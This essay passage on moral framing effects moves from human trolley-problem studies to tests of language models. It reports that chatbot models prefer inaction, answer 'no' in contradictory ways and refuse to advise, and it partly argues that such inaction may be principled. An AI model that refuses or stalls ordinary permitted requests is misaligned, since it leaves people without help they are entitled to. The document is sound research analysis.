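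Some changes of wording are not neutral. The Psychonomic Society describes an experiment by Petko Kusev and colleagues (2016) in which some participants read a fuller version of a trolley problem. It stated the consequences of both options and asked people to choose between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five to save one. The odds of choosing to save the five were nearly 20 times as high with this version as with the usual one. If 20% had chosen to save the five with the usual wording, odds 20 times as high would raise the figure to 83%, or about four times as many people.

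Kusev and colleagues conclude that people are more utilitarian when they see the full implications of their actions. However, the new wording describes leaving the trolley alone as "sacrificing" five people, and a deontologist would say that someone who refuses to kill has not sacrificed anybody. The wording therefore treats killing and letting die as equivalent, just as Spranca and colleagues did. The researchers also replaced a yes-or-no question with a choice between two sacrifices. The experiment shows that wording strongly affects people's answers, but not that the answers to the fuller version are unbiased.

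It is also unclear how to treat judgments that change with who acts. In a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, Jim can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19% said they would be obliged to shoot if they were in Jim's position, while 53% said Jim would be obliged to. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% saying they would be obliged to shoot and 9% saying Jim would be.

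Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reports these figures but doubts that the change is morally irrelevant. People know much more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and they may expect the killing to affect them differently. This objection is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if both groups had moved in the same direction. It is hard to see what philosophers know about themselves that would make them more obliged to shoot, when self-knowledge is supposed to make everyone else less obliged.

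### Order

Demaree-Cotton also collects results on how the order in which people read cases affects their judgments. In a study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of participants who read the lever case first thought it acceptable to turn the trolley, compared with 78% of those who read a footbridge case first. The order made no significant difference to judgments about pushing, which 46% of one group and 48% of the other accepted.

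An order effect may reflect learning. Someone who has just thought about pushing a man off a footbridge to his death may notice that turning the trolley also kills a man. If so, she has noticed something important, and her stricter view of pulling the lever could be the better one. Someone who reads the lever case first notices this only after she has answered it.

A researcher can test this explanation by asking a further question after everyone has read all the cases. If people had simply learned from the cases, those who read them in different orders should then give similar answers. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman ran a similar test with participants who included professional philosophers. Near the end, they asked whether killing one person as a means to saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had read the side-effect cases first,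 62% said yes, compared with 46% of those who had first read the cases about killing as a means.

These philosophers had read the same cases, and most had presumably met the principle long before. No ethical theory implies that its truth depends on the order of questions in a questionnaire. But the result needs some caution, because non-academics' answers shifted slightly in the opposite direction, and the difference among philosophers with doctorates in ethics was similar in size but not statistically significant. Philosophers' answers to a matching question about killing and letting die also did not change significantly with the order.

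The evidence about particular cases is stronger. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people to compare taking a vest from someone with failing to give someone a vest. Among ethicists with doctorates, 38% rated the two as equally good or bad when they read about the act first, but only 17% did when they read about the omission first. The corresponding figures for non-academics were 44% and 33%. Training in ethics did not obviously reduce the effect of order. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some philosophers wait and consider other versions of a case before answering, but this did not reduce the effects.

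These findings count against both judgments, because the order of the cases affects whether some people judge acts to be worse than omissions and whether others judge the two to be equal. An auditor therefore can't assume that people who judge them equal have overcome a bias.

### Are the effects too small to matter?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, so we need independent support before trusting them. Demaree-Cotton replies that the effects are usually too small to show this. If 94% of people accept an act when they read the cases in one order and 78% accept it in the other, she estimates that 84% would have given the same answer in either order. Across the significant effects she collected, that share averages about 80%.

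Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a belief is unjustified if it has a 45% chance of being wrong. Only four of the 30 significant effects in Demaree-Cotton's survey change more than 30% of answers. One of the four is the difference between "you" and "Jim", which may not be a mere framing effect. The other three come from a study with just 25 people in each order. Demaree-Cotton also expects everyday judgments to be more stable than judgments about strange dilemmas, because people hold everyday judgments more firmly.

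This is a good reply to the claim that we should distrust moral intuitions in general. But a judgment can be biased without being unreliable. A referee who wrongly favours the home team in one decision out of five is biased, even though he gets most decisions right. An auditor can therefore call a 16-point order effect a bias without dismissing the 84% of answers it doesn't change.

The figure of 80% is also a maximum. Suppose a change of wording moves 30 people out of 100 from yes to no, and another 10 from no to yes. The share saying yes falls by only 20 points, but 40 people have changed their answers. Researchers who give each version to a separate group cannot detect this. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore gave both versions to the same people. They think their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.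 A drawback of their method is that people sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the wording.

Outside the laboratory, several influences may act on a judgment at once. If three independent influences each left 80% of answers unchanged, only 51% would remain unchanged under all three. Demaree-Cotton raises this possibility but says that nobody had studied how such influences combine.

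Judgments about what matters morally may be more stable than judgments about cases. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about whether features of a case were morally relevant. If this finding is correct, it helps those who base their credence in deontology on principles rather than on reactions to cases. But the change in the philosophers' answers about killing as a means suggests that judgments about principles can be unstable too.

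### Pushing by hand

Joshua Greene and colleagues reported in 2009 that people are less willing to accept a sacrifice when the agent uses personal force, meaning that the agent's own muscles produce the force that strikes the victim. Pushing a man off a bridge involves personal force, while dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch does not. In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues repeated the experiments in 45 countries and found that personal force had an effect in every cultural group they compared.

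Personal force looks irrelevant, because the man on the bridge dies whether someone pushes him or opens a trapdoor under him. But the usual comparison between the footbridge and lever cases can't show that personal force influences people's judgments, because the cases also differ in whether the death is a means or a side effect.

Kusev and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using a switch version in which the trolley stops only because it hits the lone workman's large body. His death is therefore a means of saving the five whether the participant pushes him or hits a switch. According to the Psychonomic Society, the odds of choosing to save the five were still about five times as high with the switch as with pushing.

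Even this comparison changes something a deontologist may consider morally relevant. The switch turns an existing threat towards the workman, while the push moves the workman into its path. Foot and other philosophers have thought it matters whether someone redirects a threat or starts a new one. The trapdoor comparison removes most of this difference, since both methods move the man into the trolley's path.

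On views like Quinn's, the constraint protects the man's authority over his body, and opening a trapdoor under him disregards that authority as completely as shoving him does. A deontologist could still say that the shove wrongs him further because it is an assault on his body, but a small additional wrong would be a poor reason to forbid the shove and permit the trapdoor if both kill him to save five people.

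Greene and colleagues found that the effect of personal force depended entirely on whether the victim's death was a means. So people do not object to personal force alone. They may be responding to something like intention, which personal force may make more vivid. Participants might also doubt that a push would stop the trolley, or expect the person who pushes to suffer more afterwards. Both considerations concern consequences, so even a consequentialist could count them.

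If researchers can rule out these explanations, the influence of personal force will fail the unanimity test, unless a theory with credence gives force itself some weight. For now, the finding is best treated as doubtful.

### Harm already done

People often continue with a failing project because they have already invested in it, which economists call honouring sunk costs. In *Wronging past rights*, Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019) tested whether past harm has the same effect. They asked participants to imagine developing a cure for a disease through experiments that kill monkeys. Another company then starts selling a cheaper, more effective cure.

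In one version, the participant has already killed 900 of the 1,000 monkeys she needs. In the other, she needs only 100 and has killed none. Finishing the project would kill 100 monkeys in both versions, for a cure that is already obsolete, but participants were more willing to continue when 900 monkeys had already died. The difference was 0.68 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 when the experiments destroyed pine trees. In a similar story about bulldozing people's homes for an unnecessary highway, the difference was 0.83.

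These questions measured willingness, which can differ from moral judgment. In a further experiment, Meyers and colleagues asked 683 people whether continuing would be morally acceptable. The effect of past harm was smaller here, at 0.36 standard deviations for the monkeys and 0.31 for the homes.

No theory discussed so far can justify this. For a consequentialist, only the remaining costs and benefits matter, and they are the same in both versions. For a deontologist who believes in property rights, the last 100 homeowners have as strong a claim to their houses as the first 900 had. Wanting to make the earlier losses worthwhile is no justification either, because completing a useless highway will not achieve that.

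One possible flaw in the experiment is that a project that needs 1,000 monkeys may sound more important than one that needs 100, so some participants may have imagined a greater benefit. This seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the rival cure is explicitly better in the story. Researchers could check by keeping the size of the project the same and varying only how many others had already contributed to it.

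This bias makes people more willing to cause harm. Correcting it would bring their judgments closer to both consequentialism and deontology.

### Options that nobody should choose

Adding an option can change people's choice between two others. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) tested this with ethical decisions, including a choice between rescue plans after a natural disaster. They based the plans on the gambles in an earlier study.

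Suppose Plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people and Plan B has a 30% chance of saving 33. On average, A saves 10 people and B saves 9.9. A third plan has a 40% chance of saving 22 people. Nobody should choose it, because A offers the same chance of saving more. But adding this decoy tends to make A more popular, while adding a plan clearly worse than B tends to make B more popular. Hao and Lewis observed individual people reversing their choices in this way, in a pattern nearly identical to the one for gambles.

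The decoy gives people no reason to change their minds about A and B. Even Brown's theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the best option's well-being would not justify the change, because a decoy is never the best option and so cannot affect which other options are permitted.

But this does not show that anyone has chosen wrongly, because the plans were designed to be almost equally good. If someone thinks that A and B are equally choiceworthy, she may choose A today and B tomorrow, and both choices meet the standard. At worst, a person who picks B gives up a tenth of a life on average. To show a serious error, researchers would need to make one plan clearly better and see whether a decoy could still draw people to the other.

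The rule for combining theories can also affect whether the decoy changes the choice. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that ranks A above B because A is more likely to succeed, and 0.6 in a theory that ranks B above A because B might save more people. Under the Borda rule, B beats A by 0.2 to −0.2. With the decoy added, the first theory ranks the options A, decoy, B, and the second ranks them B, A, decoy. A then wins by 0.8 to 0.4.

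So the Borda rule produces the reversal, even though neither theory changes its ranking of A and B. An auditor who uses this rule can't call the reversal a bias merely because every theory treats the decoy as irrelevant. She can under expected choiceworthiness, where adding an option doesn't change the scores of the others.

### When some harm is unavoidable

Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, found that people accept trade-offs more readily when they cannot avoid causing harm. They asked 371 people to imagine being a doctor who could withdraw life support from dying children to save money for cancer research. Some were asked whether they would withdraw it from one child to save $60,000, and 28.6% said they would. Others had to choose between withdrawing it from one child to save $800 and from two children to save $50,000, and 69.9% chose to withdraw it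 from two.

The second group gave up an additional child for $49,200, which is less than the $60,000 that most of the first group had refused. This makes no sense for a consequentialist who values each child's remaining life equally. Most moderate deontologists should agree, because the second child's claim is no weaker than the first's.

Someone with a little credence in an absolute prohibition could give a different answer. If she can avoid breaking the prohibition, it determines her choice. If every option breaks it, and the theory treats all violations as equally forbidden, then the theory favours none of the options and her choice depends on her other theories. She might then accept a trade-off that she refused when she could avoid a violation. Berman and Kupor offer the similar psychological explanation that a principle loses its appeal when people will violate it whatever they choose.

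This defence assumes that the prohibition exists to keep the agent innocent, in which case a second violation may add little to the first. To most deontologists, whose arguments concern the victim's rights, it seems more plausible that the prohibition protects each child, which makes two violations plainly worse than one. But an auditor who includes an absolutist theory based on the agent's innocence cannot say that every theory rejects the pattern.

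The choices people made in another of their experiments are even harder to call errors. They asked 331 registered Democrats and Republicans to allocate real donations. Only 35.1% were willing to give $1 to the opposing side so that their own side got an extra $2. When both options already gave the opponents at least $2, 67.5% accepted the same exchange. Someone may reasonably care about giving nothing to a cause she opposes without having a similar reason to care whether she gives it $2 or $3.

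### Sorting the findings

| What changes the judgment | Result of the test | The best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost | Clear failure, if both versions give all the facts | The wording hints at a recommendation |
| The order of the cases | Clear failure, if everyone has read the same cases | An earlier case taught people something |
| Past harm in a plan that is now futile | Clear failure | Continuing gives the earlier losses a point |
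| Whether the agent is "you" or "Jim" | Doubtful | People know more about themselves |
| Pushing by hand | Doubtful | People infer a different intention or outcome |
| A decoy | Doubtful | The other two options are equally good |
| Whether the agent can avoid all harm to children | Doubtful | A prohibition may exist to keep the agent innocent |
| Whether a donor can avoid all support for opponents | Leave alone | People may value giving nothing to a cause they oppose |
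| Whether a death is a means or a side effect | Leave alone | Many deontologists count the difference |
| Whether someone kills or lets die | Leave alone | Almost all deontologists count the difference |

An auditor with a different list of theories could reclassify some of the doubtful findings. If she excludes absolutism and theories concerned with the agent's innocence, the choice about the dying children becomes a clear failure. An auditor who thinks that only outcomes matter could also reclassify the last two findings, but she would have to give deontology a credence of zero.

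### From a group to one person

A clear failure in a group doesn't show that any particular participant is biased. In the study by Lanteri and colleagues, 22% of those who read the footbridge case first thought it unacceptable to turn the trolley, compared with 6% of those who read the lever case first. If reading the footbridge case first made nobody more accepting of turning the trolley, then the order determined the answers of about 73% of the people who read it first and rejected turning the trolley (16 of every 22). The other 27% would have rejected it in either order.

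If a participant condemns turning the trolley after reading the footbridge case, the order probably influenced her judgment. We have no such reason to doubt her judgment if she condemns pushing the man, because the order made no significant difference to responses to that case.

The same reasoning applies to personal force. Suppose that 70% of people refuse to push the man by hand, 40% refuse to drop him through a trapdoor, and nobody refuses only the trapdoor. Then of every 70 people who refuse to push, 30 refuse because of the personal force and 40 would refuse either way. A psychologist who called a particular refusal to push a bias on this evidence alone would be wrong 57% of the time, even if every theory agreed that personal force is irrelevant.

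She could do better by asking the participant about the trapdoor as well. If the participant refuses there too, physical force did not decide her answer. If the participant accepts the trapdoor and can't point to a relevant difference, at least one of her answers is wrong. The mistake might be her refusal to push or her willingness to open the trapdoor.

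## Do omission tests on language models detect an error or a moral position?

Researchers now give language models the kinds of test that psychologists give people. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the answers of four models with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The questions were nine collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, and 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide or whether to report unethical practices. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

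Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that language models were reluctant to act whether or not acting would break a moral rule. If that is right, a deontological constraint cannot explain all of their reluctance. But Dolan gives no figures for this comparison. His example is legalising a controversial practice that would benefit public health, and it is unclear what rule that would break.

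The results on collective action problems suggest a similar conclusion. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates her job but helps many people by doing it. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it did not. A deontologist might say that people already rely on someone who has such a job, so leaving it is worse than never taking it. That could justify part of the gap, but only in problems where somebody relies on the person.

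Cheung and colleagues also varied the wording of the questions in two further studies, with 474 and 491 people. In an example from 404 Media, a woman is on an important call when her roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether she leaves the call to help, and the other asks whether she stays on it instead of helping. Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because it means that she both stays and leaves. In the study with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from an online forum, the wording changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. For the four models, the change was between 9.8 and 33.7 points, because they tended to answer "no" to both versions.

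In a final study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of the model Llama 3.1. Its developer trained the first only to predict text and fine-tuned (further trained) the second to work as a chatbot. Other researchers fine-tuned the third on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed a strong preference for inaction and a strong tendency to say "no", so Cheung and colleagues think fine-tuning for chatbots probably causes both.

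GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024 or earlier, and most of their developers have since released several newer generations.

### Wording and labels

A tendency to answer "no" cannot express a moral position, though a tendency to choose inaction might. No ethical theory implies that the roommate deserves help when the question contains "leave" but not when it contains "stay", so the effect of wording fails the unanimity test.

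The labels on the options can also change a model's answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave an old, small model, Llama 2 7B, 50,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must endanger one group or another. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. When they swapped the original labels instead, it strongly preferred Case 1 whatever the case contained.

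Oh and Demberg used a language model's answers to calculate nine moral preferences, such as saving more people or saving the young. Changing the option labels to letters reversed nearly all of these preferences. It would not matter if a label decided between two equally good options, but few moral theories imply that saving fewer people is as good as saving more.

A preference for "no" may also be common outside ethics. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. These models were also from an earlier generation.

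Sometimes a model seems to oppose an act when it is only refusing to give advice. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem in several ways. The model answered "yes" to "Should I pull the lever?" 14% of the time and gave no clear answer or refused 69% of the time. It answered "yes" 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible.

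A deontologist could accept both answers, because an act can be permissible without being something one should do. But the original prompt had only named the case. When Himmelreich described it in full and kept the word "should", GPT-4o answered "yes" every time, so its earlier reluctance was probably not a moral objection to pulling the lever. Its answers about the footbridge look much more like a moral position, because it never recommended or permitted pushing the man, however Himmelreich worded the question.

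The problem persists in newer models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas. He separately varied the direction of the question, the printed order of the answers and their labels. The largest apparent yes–no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Several of the newest models showed almost no difference when he only reversed the question, but this hid a pull towards one kind of verdict, which remained when he balanced the words and positions.

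Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model classify those decisions. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. The results largely matched those from a graded scale with no yes-or-no question. This suggests researchers can measure a model's moral judgments without forcing it to choose between two words.

### "No" in both frames

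*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed test of inaction itself, a set of 218 paired scenarios called OMIT, built from an earlier collection of ambiguous dilemmas. The two scenarios in each pair, called mirrored frames, have the same two possible outcomes, but inaction leads to a different one in each. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first frame, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for her instruction, and the question is whether she will tell him to do it. In the second, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether she will stop him.

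If she answers "no" in both frames, the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and "yes" in both frames as action bias. If she answers "yes" in one frame and "no" in the other, she favours the same outcome both times, and they call her answers frame-consistent.

To find contested cases, the researchers had a language model answer every pair from five ethical perspectives: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, Aristotelian virtue ethics, care ethics (which gives priority to relationships and the vulnerable) and contractualism (which looks for the act that nobody could reasonably reject). They kept a scenario only if at least one perspective favoured one outcome in both frames and at least one other favoured the opposite outcome in both.

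Among the eight models in the main test, the rate of answering "no" in both frames ranged from 0.063 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.550 for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 0.491 for the smaller Llama 3.1 and 0.110 for the larger. An appendix adds five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.179, Grok 4.3 at 0.119 and GLM-4.6 at 0.252. GPT-4o, one of the four models that Cheung and colleagues tested, had the lowest rate of all at 0.060.

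In this test, "no" always means inaction, so a model that tends to answer "no" for reasons unrelated to morality will appear to prefer inaction. The instructions also forbid refusals, so a model that would normally decline to answer may say "no" instead. Lee and colleagues could distinguish these effects from a preference for inaction by sometimes asking whether the driver will let her friend go ahead, so that "yes" means inaction.

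### Can both answers be right?

Suppose a model really favours inaction in both frames. For someone who cares only about outcomes, this is inconsistent unless the outcomes are equally good. If it is better for the deer to die, the driver should tell her friend to kill it in one frame and let him kill it in the other. If it is better for the deer to live, she should not tell him to kill it in the first frame and should stop him in the second.

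In the trolley case, a deontologist can consistently answer "no" both when asked whether she would pull the lever and when asked whether she would stop another bystander from pulling it. She might refuse to pull it because she would be killing someone. But that constraint applies to her own acts, and she may think she has no duty to stop others from saving five people in a way she would not. Many people would understand this position.

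Lee and colleagues assume that a perspective applied consistently will favour the same outcome in both frames. This assumption suits theories that rank outcomes without considering who brings them about. For a deontologist, what she may do depends partly on whether she would kill or allow a death, and that differs between the frames. She can therefore apply her theory consistently and favour different outcomes in the two frames.

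The assumption also affects which scenarios are in the test. Suppose the simulated utilitarian always favours killing the deer, while the other four perspectives answer "no" in both frames. Lee and colleagues would discard the scenario because nobody consistently favours letting the deer live. Yet these answers could reflect a real disagreement between a utilitarian and people who think the driver should neither order a killing nor prevent one.

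They say that their measure "does not imply that either action or inaction is morally superior". This clarification is useful, but a deontologist can agree that neither is superior in general and still object to the word "bias", which implies that her two answers conflict.

We can use a credence-weighted standard to work out when the two answers are consistent. Suppose that starting something would save a net d lives but break a constraint of weight k, and that a person has credence p in that constraint. No constraint forbids stopping it or leaving it alone. Compared with doing nothing, starting it scores d − pk and stopping it scores −d. Both scores are negative when 0 < d < pk, so doing nothing scores best in both cases.

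If pk is 5 and starting it would save a net four lives, starting scores −1 and stopping scores −4, so she should answer "no" in both frames. If it would save six, she should start it. If it would lose two, she should not start it, and she should stop it if it is already under way. Under the mixed standard, then, "no" is sometimes the right answer to both questions, but only when the gain is too small to outweigh the constraint. Without a constraint, pk is zero and answering "no" twice is consistent only when the outcomes are equally good.

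Even when there is a constraint, it does not always excuse the second "no". In some of OMIT's scenarios, the person has started the process herself. In one pair, she has promised to repay money she owes a relative. In the first frame, the question is whether she will start the repayment. In the second, she has already scheduled a bank transfer, and the question is whether she will cancel it. Someone who answers "no" both times breaks her promise in the first frame and keeps it in the second. No one else is about to act, so she cannot say that she is leaving the decision to somebody else.

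If she had instead scheduled something a constraint forbids, such as an email that betrays a friend's secret, she could hardly say she was merely allowing it to go out. Most deontologists would tell her to cancel it.

Another group of scenarios involves institutions, such as a hospital committee about to carry out its decision. Lee and colleagues excluded bosses and commanders because a model might answer "no" out of obedience. But a committee can have authority too, and someone who refuses to overrule it may be respecting that authority. She might also have answered "no" in the first frame because she thought the decision belonged to the committee.

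### Rescoring the results

Answering "yes" in both frames is much harder to defend than answering "no" in both. A person who starts something when nobody is doing it, and stops it when somebody is, has no consistent view of which outcome is better. A constraint on her own acts can't justify her answers either, because she acts both times. If we set aside ties between the outcomes, we can therefore count every double "yes" as an error and calculate how the total number of errors changes with the number of double "no"s we excuse.

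| Model tested by Lee and colleagues | "No" in both frames | "Yes" in both frames | Errors if we excuse every double "no" | Errors if we excuse none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 1% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 2% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 5% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 23% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.179 | 0.005 | Under 1% | 18% |
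| Grok 4.3 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 15% | 27% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest omission rate in this table, but it makes the most errors if we excuse every double "no". Gemma 3 12B has either one of the best results or the worst, depending on whether we excuse its inaction. Lee and colleagues also warn that a low omission rate alone does not show that a model is consistent.

Their simulated Kantian lets us narrow the range. In 166 of the 218 scenarios, it consistently favoured one outcome and the simulated utilitarian favoured the other. It therefore answered "no" twice in at most 52 scenarios. Gemma 3 12B did so in about 120, so at least 68 of its double "no"s differed from the Kantian's answers. If the simulation is accurate, Gemma's error rate is at least 32%, and Kantian deontology cannot justify most of its inaction.

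But the simulation may not be accurate. Lee and colleagues told the model to check whether an act followed rules that everyone could adopt and whether it treated people merely as means, but they did not mention the doing/allowing distinction. A model asked to reason like Quinn or Foot might answer "no" in both frames more often. Lee and colleagues plan to release the simulated answers with the scenarios, so others can check this.

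Cheung and colleagues found that language models tend to answer "no" when the wording changes. This is an error under every moral theory, and most of the gap in the collective action problems probably is too. We cannot call the preference for inaction in the 13 moral dilemmas an error without knowing which acts would break a constraint and how much good they would do.

### Why might disagreement lead to more inaction?

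Lee and colleagues found more double "no"s in the scenarios on which the five perspectives disagreed. The average rate across the eight models was about 0.30 in the selected scenarios, compared with 0.12 in a random sample of the scenarios they had rejected. The rate rose steadily with the number of different answer patterns among the five perspectives.

Omission tests suggest that language models fall back on inaction when a choice is difficult. That would be a bias if difficulty made the models do nothing regardless of what was at stake. But their inaction might also be caution under moral uncertainty.

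The mixed standard supports this defence only when acting would break a constraint. When theories disagree about which outcome is better, the average gain from acting tends to be small. A small gain is less likely to outweigh the constraint, so we should expect answering "no" in both frames to be defensible more often. If no constraint is involved, disagreement alone gives no reason to answer "no" twice, because even a slight preference for one outcome requires different answers in the two frames.

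Ordinary caution does not help much either. Killing the deer cannot be undone, so a driver who wants to keep her options open might wait before telling her friend to do it, and for the same reason she should stop him if he is about to. She would then answer "no" in the first frame and "yes" in the second.

Part of the trend may also come from how Lee and colleagues measured disagreement. There are only four possible pairs of answers, and two of them favour a consistent outcome. Whenever the perspectives produce three different pairs, at least one perspective must have answered "no" twice or "yes" twice. So the scenarios with the most disagreement are always ones in which a language model gave the same answer in both frames. Other models may well do the same. We cannot tell from the published results how much of the trend comes from the measure, from bias or from defensible caution.

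### A test that could separate them

The tests don't record whether acting would break a constraint. Before testing any model, several people could read each frame and record whether starting or stopping the process would wrong somebody, whether the person deciding has a duty to act, and whether she set the process in motion herself. They should also agree in advance on the list of theories and the range of credences and weights, as an auditor of human judgments should.

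Answering "no" in both frames would then count as a bias only where no constraint or similar reason could justify it. The repayment scenario would still count, because doing nothing can break a promise. If the people classifying the scenarios disagreed about a case, the researchers could report it separately.

Suppose a model answers "no" twice in 30% of scenarios, and half of the scenarios involve a constraint. If the rate is 30% in both halves, the constraint makes no difference, and the model appears simply to prefer inaction. If the rate is 50% with a constraint and 10% without one, most of the model's inaction follows the pattern a deontologist would expect, and only the 10% would clearly count as bias. Lee and colleagues' method gives the same overall rate of 30% in both cases.

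The researchers would also need versions of the questions in which "yes" means inaction, and could let the models answer in their own words, as Huang did. Otherwise they might interpret a preference for the word "no" as a moral position.

### Should developers remove the preference?

Developers may have good reasons to restrict what a model does without asking it to stop other people from doing the same things. Suppose a company's principles forbid its model to delete a customer's records without permission, but do not tell it to stop an employee who is about to delete them. The model should refuse to delete the records itself, but it may be right not to interfere with the employee, who may know something it doesn't. OMIT would score these two answers as a bias, although they are what the company intended.

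Even a consequentialist could support such principles, because a model that intervened whenever it expected harm would sometimes be wrong and might do more damage than one that left the decision to people. An auditor should therefore read a developer's published principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, before treating inaction as a defect. In particular, she should check whether a prohibition restricts only what the model does or also requires it to prevent others from doing the same thing. Publishing a principle does not make it correct, but it lets critics tell whether to object to the training or to the principle.

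Comparing versions of Llama 3.1 cannot settle this question. Fine-tuning seems to have introduced both the preference for inaction and the tendency to say "no". It is hard to believe that any developer wanted the latter, but the preference for inaction could be deliberate, accidental or a mixture.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that anyone who corrects a bias has to choose what should replace it. They imagine a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. Neither a car that never changes course nor one that always turns to save the larger number is neutral. Reducing the preference for inaction makes the car more likely to turn, which is an improvement only if the moral view that favours saving the larger number is right.

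Lee and colleagues tried to reduce omission bias by telling the models to reason step by step before answering. The average rate of double "no" answers fell from 0.300 to 0.140, while the rate of double "yes" answers rose from 0.062 to 0.143. Total inconsistency fell, so this is progress if every double "no" was a mistake. But if many of them were defensible, the instruction replaced reasonable answers with answers that almost no theory supports.

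Dentella and colleagues also apply their argument to the yes–no bias, where it is less persuasive. Although we need a moral view to decide whether the person should help her roommate, we can see without one that the answer should not depend on how someone words the question. A developer can aim for consistency without first deciding which answer is right.

Another approach puts the credences into the system itself. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, cite four papers from 2017 to 2021 that used moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups. In their own model, a theory's credence represents the share of people who endorse it. This is a reasonable way to represent a divided public, but as with the survey of philosophers, a theory's popularity is not the probability that it is true.

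A system that maximised expected choiceworthiness would sometimes answer "no" in both frames by design. Anyone who counted this as bias would be criticising the theories or credences that the system's designers had chosen, and the designers could reasonably ask for an argument against those choices.

Szabo and Modgil think credences should also change with the circumstances. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a store of insulin in another, which might save many more lives if the blockade continues. Under a simple rule, the robot would help the person in immediate danger, while a utilitarian calculation favours the insulin. But the robot has little time or computing power, so its forecast about the blockade may be wrong. Szabo and Modgil would therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism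 when the robot evaluates the room with the insulin.

They show that this can make the system reject an option that every theory prefers. Suppose, in a different case, that utilitarianism gives the left room 10 points and the right room 8, while deontology gives them 2 and 1. With equal credences, the left room wins by 6 to 4.5. If we change the credences for the left room only, to 0.1 in utilitarianism and 0.9 in deontology, its score falls to 2.8 and the right room wins.

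Szabo and Modgil do not think this result is necessarily a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when we combine the groups. But the robot's limited computing power is a reason to doubt its forecast rather than utilitarianism. It would be simpler to keep the same credences for both rooms and lower the estimate of how many lives the insulin will save. The left room's utilitarian score would then fall, and the robot would not have to reject an option that both theories still preferred.
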